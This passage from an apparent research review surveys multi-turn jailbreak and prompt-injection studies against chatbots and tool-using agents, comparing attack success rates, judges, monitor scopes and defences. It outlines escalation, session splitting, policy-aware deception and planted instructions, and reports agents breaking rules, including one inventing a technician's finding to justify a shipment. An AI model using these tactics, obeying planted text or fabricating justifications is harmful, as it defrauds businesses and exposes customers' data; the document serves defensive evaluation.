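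*SpecGuard* (2026) makes the more general criticism that existing taxonomies describe attacks but can't be run as a check on a live conversation. This is fair, because a developer who knows that an attack is a "gradual escalation" still needs a way to measure escalation. The review is more helpful on what information a safeguard would need.

### Observation scope

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish three observation scopes. A turn-level safeguard inspects the current message, the reply and perhaps some local context. A session-level safeguard has the full history of one conversation. A cross-session safeguard can link several conversations, including branches of the same one. For each method, they recorded the narrowest scope at which the harmful goal becomes visible. This was one turn for 6 methods, one session for 28 and several linked sessions or branches for 11.

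The table applies the usual scope for each group to the shop's support agent. The counts total more than 45 because most methods have several labels.

| Group | Methods with this label | Usual narrowest scope | What the shop could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | 40 | Session | General questions about refunds drift towards an exception to the rules |
| Strategy revision | 32 | Session | The same refund request returns with a new justification after each refusal |
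| Branching | 8 | Cross-session | Several chats about one order share an opening and then diverge |
| Session splitting | 3 | Cross-session | Different accounts each ask for part of the same customer's details |

If an attack combines techniques from several groups, a safeguard needs the widest scope that any of those groups requires. Tempest, for example, revises its strategy but also branches into parallel conversations, so a safeguard that reads one whole session could still miss the coordination between branches.

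The review covers attacks that hide their goal, but it classifies six methods as visible in a single turn. At least two of these follow fixed plans that become more direct over time, so a late message may be explicit enough to recognise. The classification is also not entirely consistent, since the summary table treats Crescendo's strategy revision as visible in one turn, but the full list of methods gives Crescendo the session scope.

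The reviewers judged these scopes from descriptions of the attacks. They didn't run a detector at each scope and compare the results. Their own experiments cover only escalation and strategy revision, and examine why attacks work. They found no implementations of branching or session splitting that suited controlled tests, so the case for cross-session observation rests on analysis alone. That case is still strong for session splitting, because no single session contains the full goal.

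A safeguard also has to act in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when a tool call carries out the attacker's goal. An alarm before the window interrupts an agent that has done nothing wrong, and an alarm after it is too late to prevent the harm. In their benchmark, the median window was 10 messages long when the user had split up a harmful task, but only 2 when the attack was a prompt injection. If the shop reviewed each session overnight, the review would have the right scope for most of the 45 methods, but it would happen after the shop had paid the refunds.

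### The shop's support agent

Most of the methods in the review try to make a model write harmful text, which limits how far the mapping applies to the shop. The only examples Li, Wulianghai and colleagues give of attacks that work through tools or stored files are context-fractured decomposition and STAC (2025), which combines individually innocent tool calls into a dangerous chain. When Microsoft described Crescendo in 2024, it said that the attack defeated content filtering but didn't directly threaten other users' privacy or the system's security. The same kind of persuasion can do more harm to an agent's customers and business than it can through a chatbot, because the agent can open customer records and pay refunds.

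*TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with tool-using agents, includes a case much like the shop's. The agent told a customer with a damaged sofa which steps had to be completed before it could send a replacement. The customer then replied as though those steps were done. The agent shipped the replacement and recorded a technician's finding as the reason, although no technician had visited.

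The customer's message looked like ordinary consent, so a turn-level filter had nothing to flag. A session-level safeguard could have compared the message with the steps the agent had just described. But a check that looked only for a valid reason in the tool call would have allowed the call, because the agent had made one up. Code that looked up the technician's visit in the booking records could have blocked the shipment without reading the conversation.

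Observation scope therefore matters much less for rules that code can check against reliable records, such as the record of who placed an order. Even a limit on total refunds per order works across sessions, because the database keeps the total after the conversation ends.

The scope matters more when the shop has to rely on what customers say. After a refusal, a customer could give a different account of the broken kettle in each new session, and each session would look consistent by itself. The shop could store each account with the order, so that the person or model reviewing the next request sees the earlier versions. This would link the sessions relevant to that refund without a monitor having to search every customer's conversations.

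Disclosure is harder to control in this way when the agent is allowed to answer each question on its own, as with the HR assistant's pay averages. If two colleagues each ask for one average, no order number links their sessions, so a monitor would have to compare questions across the whole workforce and record who asked about whose pay.

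## Benchmark experiments: how much do extra turns matter?

Most widely used safety benchmarks send a model one message and score one reply, as Conley and Chang point out in *Proprietary Problems* (2026). If attacks over several turns work much better, a model could do well on those benchmarks and still be vulnerable to a patient attacker. Experiments tend to find higher attack success rates over several turns. But a longer conversation also gives the attacker more attempts and the judge more replies to score, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the conversation itself.

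### Fifteen proprietary models

Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells products for securing AI systems. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would add. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn test had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks per model. In this test, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

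Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks. The models also ranked differently under the two kinds of attack, as these seven examples show.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
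| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro resisted single prompts better than Nova 2 Lite did, but multi-turn attacks on it succeeded about nine times as often. A buyer who compared only the single-turn scores would have picked the model that did far worse against multi-turn attacks.

Attack success rates fell by 26 to 35 percentage points between Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests for all three of Amazon's Nova models, although SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn attacks* (2026) said that rates climbed sharply for every model. Extra turns can't easily explain a fall, because an attacker who may send several messages can always stop after the first. The two tests probably contained different requests. The weakest areas in the single-turn test included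 profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories included murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract the system prompt. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't measure the effect of extra turns, even for GPT-5.4, whose rate rose ninefold.

The comparison between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast is cleaner because only one setting differed. Turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers, roughly halved the multi-turn rate and reduced the single-turn rate by less.

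Conley and Chang don't report a turn limit or describe the judge. They took the success labels from an earlier stage of Cisco's work and didn't check them again. They also counted attacks rather than conversations, and the average conversation contained almost five attacks. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about ±3 points for a model with a rate of 12%, but the real margins are probably wider because attacks in the same conversation may succeed or fail together. Seven of the models had multi-turn rates between 11% and 16%, so their ranking is unreliable.

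The same two researchers had published a similar test of eight open-weight models in November 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. The highest success rate was 92.78%, against Mistral Large-2.

### Reasoning models as attackers

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver told four reasoning models to jailbreak nine other models. The attackers' instructions included some general persuasion strategies, and no human intervened after that. The researchers tested 70 harmful requests in conversations of 10 turns. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, and a reply counted as a jailbreak only if all three gave it a 5.

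The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests received a top-scoring reply from at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairs. With 10 turns per conversation, each request had 360 chances to receive such a reply.

The rates for individual targets are more informative, although each still combines results from four attackers. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to 90% of the requests and GPT-4o to 61%, but Claude 4 Sonnet did so for only two of the 70. If we count replies instead of requests, the share with the top score ranged from 2.3% for requests about drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime.

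Hagendorff and colleagues also ran two control experiments. In the first, they sent the requests directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 was again the most compliant, giving a top-scoring reply to about 4% of them. But each target gave only one reply to a direct request, compared with 40 replies to the four attackers combined. The difference between the direct and attacker-led results therefore reflects both persuasion and the greater number of chances.

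The second control kept the 10 turns and the instructions but used DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, as the attacker. Only 4 of 900 replies received the top score, so ten turns achieve very little if the attacker uses them badly. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack, which seems too strong because they tested only one attacker without it. Reasoning didn't guarantee success either, since Qwen3 235B, one of the four reasoning models, succeeded with just 13% of the requests across all nine targets, partly because its messages kept revealing the attack's goal.

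Making the conversations longer than 10 turns didn't improve the results. Three of the four attackers had already reached their highest harm score before the tenth turn.

The researchers also tested a simple defence, which attached a fixed reminder to every message the target received. The reminder was an instruction to refuse firmly if any earlier message had requested, encouraged or escalated towards something harmful. On ten of the requests, with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, 5 of 900 replies received the top score. The mean maximum harm score was 2.6, compared with 4.0 in the main experiment. The researchers didn't measure how often the reminder made models refuse legitimate requests.

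### Escalation or repetition

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues compared three ways of making the same 100 harmful requests, to separate the effect of a well-planned conversation from the effect of more attempts. The first made each request once. The second repeated it up to 10 times, with minor rewording after each refusal. The third used Foot-in-the-Door, which starts with safe related topics and gradually becomes more sensitive, also with a limit of 10 turns.

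| Target model | One direct request | Repeated request | Organised escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition helped surprisingly little. Ten attempts succeeded for 18% of the requests to GPT-4o, compared with the 72% or so expected if every request had a 12% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts were independent. Perhaps most of the requests had almost no chance however the attacker reworded them, or perhaps each refusal in the conversation made the next one more likely.

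This is good evidence that organised escalation helps the attacker beyond the effect of sending more messages, at least for these models, which are all fairly old. But the experiment compares escalation with a simple form of repetition, in which the attacker stayed in one conversation and changed only the wording. Someone who wanted a stranger's refund could open a new chat each time and invent a different story, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

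A second experiment in the same paper gave weaker support. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tested seven older open models with organised conversations and two less organised versions of the same length. The organised version had the highest success rate overall, but on three of the models one of the alternatives did just as well.

They also varied how the attacker planned, keeping the turn limit and number of retries the same. Against Gemini-3.1-Flash, the newest target, an attacker that followed one fixed plan succeeded with 27% of the requests, while one that used a language model to reconsider its plan based on the whole conversation succeeded with 47%. The second attacker also had several plans to choose from, so adapting to the replies may account for only part of the gain.

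### Search budgets and judges

Published attacks differ greatly in how many times they may retry or start again. To find out how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues ran five of them on the same 159 harmful requests. They first used each attack's original settings, with up to 50 interactions with the target. They then allowed at most 10 interactions and three retries per turn, and no fresh starts. Separately, they checked what happened if a success had to satisfy three automated judges instead of only the attack's own. The results for GPT-5 were:

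| Attack | Original settings | At most 10 interactions | All three judges agree | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Under the original settings, Crescendo was the weakest of the five attacks on GPT-5. With both restrictions, it ranked second. It was the strongest attack on the other three targets, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.

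The smaller budget roughly halved the success rates of Chain of Attack, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, so much of their apparent strength came from extra searching. But it still allowed 10 interactions, so the experiment explains differences between multi-turn attacks better than it explains the difference between a conversation and a single message.

Searching doesn't fully explain even the differences between attacks. When Zhang and colleagues replaced one component of Crescendo at a time, changing how it wrote its messages affected the success rate more than changing how it reworded or retried them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two best attacks under the strict conditions, may do better because they write each new message in response to the conversation so far.

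The choice of judge made an even bigger difference for Foot-in-the-Door. Against GPT-4o, its success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues had used this attack with a single judge, GPT-4o itself, and counted any reply that scored at least 4 out of 5 as a success. Their 71% might have been much lower with stricter scoring.

That wouldn't necessarily remove the advantage of escalation, since they scored repeated requests the same way. But it would shrink the advantage if escalating conversations tend to produce borderline replies, such as ones that discuss the topic without quite answering the request. Rescoring the same conversations with several judges, and having people check the disagreements, would help settle this.

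Requiring all the judges to agree is also imperfect, because a judge that too rarely labels something a jailbreak can overrule two others that are right.

Hagendorff and colleagues measured how well their three judges agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.52. The intraclass correlation, which counts close scores as partial agreement, averaged 0.88. The judges therefore largely agreed on which replies were worse, but often disagreed about the exact score. This matters because the study's definition of success depends on an exact score.

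They also scored 100 randomly chosen replies themselves, and their average scores matched the judges' very closely. But top scores were rare, so the sample probably contained fewer than ten. The check therefore supports the judges' use of the scale as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence that they applied the jailbreak threshold correctly.

### Attacks without most of the conversation

In *One-Shot is Enough*, later published by the Association for Computational Linguistics as *M2S*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) converted successful multi-turn jailbreaks written by people into single prompts. The success rate of these prompts reached 95.9% on Mistral-7B, according to *Quick-Take One-Shot is Enough* (2025), a summary by AIM Intelligence, where several of the researchers work. On GPT-4o, their success rate was 17.5 percentage points higher than that of the original conversations.

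If a single prompt works as well as the conversation it came from, the model doesn't need the back-and-forth to comply. But the people who wrote the conversations could see the model's replies as they wrote, and the single prompt benefits from whatever they learned. An attacker starting from nothing doesn't have that advantage.

The October 2026 paper *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* used a stricter test, which left the attacker's messages unchanged. The researchers removed the earliest messages from a successful attack and sent the rest in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. They looked for the shortest series of final messages that still reached the same score. Across 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, that series contained 51% of the original messages on average. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks needed only their last message.

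The paper distinguishes replaying an attack from discovering it, because the earlier turns may have helped the attacker work out what to ask later. The results also involve some luck, since a shorter series counted if it worked in one replay. The paper suggests that repeated replays would give more reliable estimates. Even so, 51% of a five-turn attack is about two and a half messages, which means many of these attacks did need some of the conversation.

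The same paper has some of the most recent evidence on extra turns. X-Teaming had five turns to get a model to comply with each of 159 harmful requests, and could continue the conversation for up to five more if it failed. The additional turns raised its success rate from 13.8% to 22.0% on GPT-5.6 Luna, from 23.9% to 34.0% on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 46.5% to 54.7% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Across six target models, the average gain was 8.8 percentage points for X-Teaming and 14.2 for ActorBreaker. Extra turns therefore still help against newer models. However, this part of the study did not compare them with five more single-message attempts, so the gain could come from the conversation or from the extra chances.

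Despite these results, it can still be useful for a safeguard to read the whole conversation, because a turn-level filter never checks together what an attacker spreads over five turns. Extra turns might therefore matter more for getting past a filter than for persuading the model, and most of these experiments tested only the model.

### Best-of-n scores and selected prompts

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger benchmark of 10,389 prepared attacks, each two to six turns long, covering 2,665 distinct harmful goals. The paper reports results as ASR@N, the share of attacks that succeed at least once in N trials, for N = 1, 5 and 10.

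The rate can rise steeply with the number of attempts, N. ASR@1 is closer to the risk from someone who tries once, and ASR@10 to the risk from someone who can keep opening new chats. Comparing one study's ASR@10 with another's ASR@1 would make the first study's model look much weaker even if the two models were identical.

Benchmark results also depend on how researchers choose the attacks. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained attack-writing models on prompts that had already worked, and kept the new prompts that succeeded against several target models. On a small DeepSeek model, the finished benchmark had a success rate up to 54.0% higher than the next-best dataset. This makes it a demanding test, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, because the selection process removed most kinds of failed attack.

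On the other hand, the attacks are fixed in advance. If the model refuses the second message, the benchmark still sends the third as planned, whereas a person or an adaptive program would try something else. A low score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who adapts to refusals.

To test whether conversation matters for their own model, a developer would need to use the same requests, judge and number of attempts for single-message and multi-turn attacks. For example, they could compare ten single messages, each sent in a new chat, with one ten-turn conversation, and score every reply. Both attacks would also need similar effort, since a carefully planned conversation will usually beat ten careless messages. None of the experiments here meets all of these conditions, although Li, Wulianghai and colleagues came fairly close.

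### From harmful text to unauthorised actions

All of these benchmarks count harmful text, and even that is hard to verify, because a reply can look like detailed instructions and still be wrong. Hagendorff and colleagues checked some of the jailbroken replies for accuracy, but they couldn't check them all or run every piece of harmful code.

A wrongful refund is easier to score, because it can be checked against the shop's records without a judge model. It is harder to predict how success rates on text benchmarks would carry over to the shop. They could be too high, because a deterministic check in the shop could still block the refund after ten turns of persuasion have led the model to attempt it, and text benchmarks have no such check.

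They could also be too low, because a refund request doesn't look dangerous and a simple lie in the first message may be enough to get one approved. Conley and Chang acknowledge that their prompts may under-represent failures that involve tools or a lot of context, and that their results don't fully represent applications with their own controls. To find out how many turns it takes to get a wrongful refund, a tester has to give the model the refund tool and see what it does.

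## Experiments where the model itself must refuse unauthorised actions

Researchers at IBM ran a test of this kind in 2025, with agents for an airline and an online shop. The agents had tools and a written policy, but no code or second model checked their tool calls, so only the model's own refusal could prevent a forbidden action. Other studies have used similar set-ups, but they differ a lot in what the attacker could do and what counted as success.

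### Customers who know the policy

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) adapts τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and the agent passes if its tool calls match the ones the policy requires. The simulated customer has no strategy for getting round the rules, so a good score is evidence that the agent can serve cooperative customers, but not that it can resist a dishonest one.

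Nakash and colleagues kept the 20 airline tasks, out of 50, in which the customer wanted something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify. They found these by running an agent with no policy on all 50 tasks, comparing its actions with the permitted ones and inspecting the differences by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action, so an agent that got confused and did nothing would pass this test, though it would fail τ-bench.

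They then compared a customer who just asked for something the policy forbade with one who first read the agent's policy and planned which facts to misstate or leave out. Each customer made four attempts at every request, with up to 30 turns per attempt. When GPT-4o played both the customer and the agent, the first kind of customer succeeded in 34 of 80 attempts (42.5%) and the policy-aware kind in 56 (70%). Deception therefore explains only part of the 70% success rate, because the agent often broke its policy even for the customer with no strategy.

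Across all 25 pairings of five models, knowing the policy raised the attacker's average success rate from 46.7% to 61.1%. The gain varied by pairing and was only about one percentage point when GPT-4o attacked DeepSeek-V3.

Knowing the policy helped the attacker more than applying pressure. When the researchers removed the component that analysed the policy, the success rate against GPT-4o fell from 70% to 55%. Emotional appeals succeeded 50% of the time. A well-known generic jailbreak succeeded 35% of the time, less often than a plain request. The policy-aware customer could read the agent's whole policy, which is realistic for an airline's published ticket rules but less so for a shop's internal refund limits.

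For the retail agent, the researchers added a rule that it must verify the customer's identity before sensitive actions, and a tool for doing so. The policy-aware customer got GPT-4o to skip the check in 2.5% of attempts and Qwen2.5 70B in 31.7%. Over four attempts at each of 30 requests, the customer succeeded at least once on 2 requests against GPT-4o and on 14 against Qwen. This rule requires no judgement, so a few lines of code could enforce it by blocking every sensitive call until the verification tool had returned a success.

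Nakash and colleagues tried three prompt-based defences. The first put the policy inside special tags and told the agent that the policy outranked both the system prompt and the user's messages, but the agent still didn't follow it consistently. The second repeated the full policy before each of the agent's steps. The third used another model to pick out the policy passages relevant to the current request and repeated only those. The third worked best, but the policy-aware customer still succeeded on more than 80% of the airline requests when it had four attempts at each.

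### Steps that are harmless on their own

A policy can also fail when each request looks acceptable, as with two £150 refunds on the same order. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models against attacks in which individually harmless tool calls add up to a harmful result. It used 483 generated cases in simulated environments, including banking, travel and office work.

The attacker had three turns to get the agent to make the last call in the series. By the third turn, the attack's success rate was above 90% for seven of the eight models, including 93.4% for GPT-4.1. The rate for Magistral Small was 77.8%. That model also rarely refused, so Li, He and colleagues attribute its lower rate to a lack of ability.

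These figures cover only the last step of each attack. The agent received the earlier requests and tool calls as a ready-made history, so it had no chance to refuse them or act differently. It would probably have agreed to most of them, since they were harmless. But if it had acted differently, the conditions for the last step might not have been met. The 93.4% therefore does not measure an attacker's chance of success when starting from an empty conversation.

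The researchers also tried a single message with the same final goal and no history on 390 of the cases. It succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. The history probably helped, but the full attack also had more turns to recover from a failure.

The 72.8% is surprisingly high. Agents refused only 0.5% of the single messages, and the judge model rated only 1% of them as looking harmful. Much of what the benchmark measures may therefore be a general willingness to carry out ordinary-looking requests. A case counts as a success if the agent reaches the attacker's goal, whether or not the agent's instructions prohibited it. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged the results.

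Li, He and colleagues tested four defence prompts on GPT-4.1. The best one required the agent to analyse the whole conversation before every tool call. The agent had to identify everyone the call might affect, list the possible harms and benefits for each, weigh these by severity and likelihood, and refuse if the harms were greater.

| Defence prompt | Attack success, first turn | By the third turn |
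|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Mark the user's text with a special character, to set it apart from the system's instructions | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| List ten common failures to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarise the user's intent over the whole conversation | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |

The best prompt thus lost most of its advantage within three turns, because the attacker could adjust after a refusal and ask again. Software outside the model could have preserved some of that advantage by ending the conversation after a refusal. The agent refused 29.8% of the attacks on the first turn, so the success rate could not then have risen above about 70%, although an attacker could still open a new session. The prompt may also make the agent refuse legitimate requests, and none of the study's three measures covers such refusals.

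### Attackers who learn between sessions

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested an attacker that opens a new session after every failure. They wrote 21 scenarios in which an agent must protect a secret or make a decision while reading text that the attacker controls. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Each of the nine pairings played five contests per scenario, for a total of 945 contests of up to 15 rounds each.

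In the first round, the attacks succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Over all 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. Jain and colleagues' abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gave a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0%. The rates were still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more failures.

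The attacker remembers every earlier attempt and reply, but the defender starts each round with no memory, so a refusal in one round can't make it more suspicious in the next. This is like a customer opening a new chat with a shop after each refusal, having worked out what went wrong, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model holds out in a long conversation. A safeguard that reads one whole session would see only a single attempt.

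The attackers did better than repetition alone would predict. If every round had the same chance of success as the first, about 0.3%, attackers would have succeeded in roughly 5% of contests by round 15, but they succeeded in 11.4%. Jain and colleagues also tested on three scenarios whether seeing earlier attempts helped. With 15 attempts each, attackers who could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and those who couldn't succeeded in none of 36.

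In another experiment, the defender could remember the earlier rounds. The attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%, so the longer shared history helped the defender. The attacker was at a disadvantage because its instructions still described each round as a new session, but its success rate was even lower, at 14.8%, with instructions written for a continuing conversation.

Almost all of the fall from 57.4% to 31.5% came from one scenario, in which the agent turns a meeting transcript into a list of tasks. Successful attacks in that scenario fell from 13 of 18 to 1. They fell only from 13 to 11 in a scenario about another user's password, and stayed at 5 in one about false claims of authority. These results therefore don't show that memory protects agents in general.

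Opus and GPT-5.4 also differ greatly despite their similar totals. In a larger test of the password scenario, Opus disclosed the secret in 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. Gemini accepted the false authority in 26 of 60, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none. A company that chose a model by overall score could easily pick one that is weak on the rule it most needs to enforce.

A defence prompt had similarly uneven results. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph that told the agent to trust the main material over later additions that contradicted it, and to treat such additions as possibly injected. Over six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In the two scenarios about false authority, successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 and 10 of 45 to none. The password scenario stayed at 18 of 45, which makes sense because an agent can leak a password without reading anything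 contradictory. The agents gave helpful replies to 23 of 30 harmless requests with the paragraph and 22 without it, so it didn't seem to make them less useful, but this was a very small check.

The code around the model can also matter a great deal. Jain and colleagues ran an open competition in which every team had to use the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, but could write its own software around it. Attack success rates ranged from 8.5% to 32.2%, excluding two teams whose software often failed. The safer entries were not noticeably less helpful on harmless tasks.

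No tools ran in the main experiment. A program checked the agent's output for a forbidden decision or text, and some of these checks were debatable. The scenario with the most successes, 30 of the 108, involved drafting replies to support tickets. Its check counted any draft containing a banned referral code as a success, even a reply to the attacker's own ticket. The checks also missed some disclosures, and a broader rule raised the total number of successes to 152.

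### Public competitions

Automated attacks are limited to what the attacking model can generate and does not refuse to write. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute instead invited the public to attack agents. The competition covered 22 models and 44 target behaviours and offered $171,800 in prizes. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025).

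Each agent had simulated tools and a set of rules in its prompt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the competition, gives the example of a medical clerk who may look up only the current user's record. This rule is almost the same as the shop's rule about customer records. Code could enforce it by comparing two ID numbers, but the competition relied on the model alone to refuse requests for another patient's file.

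*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants got every model to break the rules in every scenario. Automated judges first decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and people at the UK and US institutes heard appeals. Gray Swan reported success rates of 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models.

Participants could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in material that it read. The paper reports average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. These rates are per user session, so they aren't comparable with the 3.4% figure, which covers all attempts. They suggest that a shop should worry at least as much about instructions hidden in material its agent reads as about direct attacks from customers.

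The organisers then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks for a benchmark called ART. With one attempt per behaviour, these attacks got models to break between 20% and 60% of the rules. With ten attempts, most models broke close to 100% of them. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks.

The successor competition covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could retry as often as they liked, but each attempt gave the agent one turn, so the competition did not test multi-turn persuasion.

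In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. The headline success rates therefore understate how often agents did something unauthorised. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the conditions for the reply.

The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. However, participants knew much more than real attackers usually do, because they were told the exact action they had to trigger and could see the conversation in which their text would appear.

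*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a challenge with a very different result. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to extract a secret. Its only reported defence was a short list of rules in the prompt, including one against revealing credentials in response to anything in an email. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this would put the success rate below about 0.05%.

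The same model gave away a password in half of Jain and colleagues' larger test, possibly because Irarrázaval's secret was in a file, while Jain and colleagues put the password directly into the model's context. Their attackers also received every reply and the scorer's feedback. A rule in a prompt may withstand thousands of casual attempts and still fail against an attacker who gets detailed feedback.

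### Different successes, different models

The headline rates run from 0.5% to over 90%, but they measure different things.

| Study | What the attacker could do | What counted as success | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakash and colleagues | Talk to the agent for up to 30 turns, knowing its policy | The agent carried out a specific forbidden action | GPT-4o and four others from the same period |
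| Li, He and colleagues | Send up to three messages after a ready-made history | A judge model decided that the agent had fully reached the harmful goal | GPT-4.1 and seven others |
| Jain and colleagues | Try 15 fresh sessions and learn from each | A program found a forbidden decision or text in the output | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Chat or plant instructions, with many attempts | Automated judges, or people on appeal, found a broken rule | 22 models from early 2025 or before |
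| Dziemian and colleagues | Plant instructions, with many attempts | Usually a harmful action that the final reply also concealed | 13 models, mostly from 2025 |

Companies have replaced all the main models in the three 2025 studies, so the studies' exact rates are probably out of date. Anthropic stopped reporting ART results in mid-2026 because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases, a big change from the near-total failure of 2025. The models in *Adaptive Adversaries* are newer but also no longer the latest.

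The successor competition has held further rounds up to August 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan uses the attacks to build new benchmarks. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1. The chance was 9.2% against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most. Anthropic's safety classifiers passed 23% of Fable's runs to an older model, but that model was about equally robust.

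That benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. The same report includes a test with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts per scenario, Shade succeeded at least once in 31 of 40 coding scenarios against Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5 failed in 13 of the 40 in Anthropic's July report but in 27 in September's, perhaps because Gray Swan had improved the attacker in between. A low attack success rate can therefore become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

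Both of these recent tests use planted instructions, so they don't show how the newest models respond to a customer who lies about an order over several turns. Nakash et al. and the 2025 competition tested whether models follow written rules in direct conversations, but they used models from early 2025 or before.

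## Experiments on personal-data filters and on withholding the data

Claude Opus 4.6 did not reveal a secret in one test but often revealed a password in another, so developers have good reason not to rely on the model's refusals alone. They can filter the text that enters or leaves the model, or keep personal data from reaching it.

Filters fail in two ways. A filter may miss personal data, for example when a reply spells out a phone number in words. Or it may detect an address but be unable to check whether the customer is allowed to see it. Better detection would help only with the first problem.

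### Data that the filter doesn't recognise

Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, gave six models made-up personal data, such as an email address or a job title, and then asked for it back. The policy was that the models shouldn't repeat it. They ran 100 tests for each of 11 types of data. On average, the models repeated the data in 52.3% of tests when asked directly and in 86.3% when asked to reason step by step.

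They then ran five filters over the step-by-step answers. DeepSeek-R1 had disclosed the data in 847 of its 1,100 answers, and the filters caught very different shares of these leaks.

| Filter | All leaks caught | Emails | Names | Social security numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 33% | 89 of 89 | 0 of 100 | 13 of 50 |
| Simple classifier based on word frequencies | 20% | 33 of 89 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 50 |
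| GLiNER2, a named-entity model | 98% | 89 of 89 | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| o4-mini as a judge | 29% | 61 of 89 | 34 of 100 | 23 of 50 |
| Claude Opus as a judge | 61% | 37 of 89 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 |

The pattern filter missed every name because it had no pattern for names. It also missed many items it had patterns for, including half of the phone numbers. Its phone pattern looked for a plus sign, so it probably missed numbers written without one.

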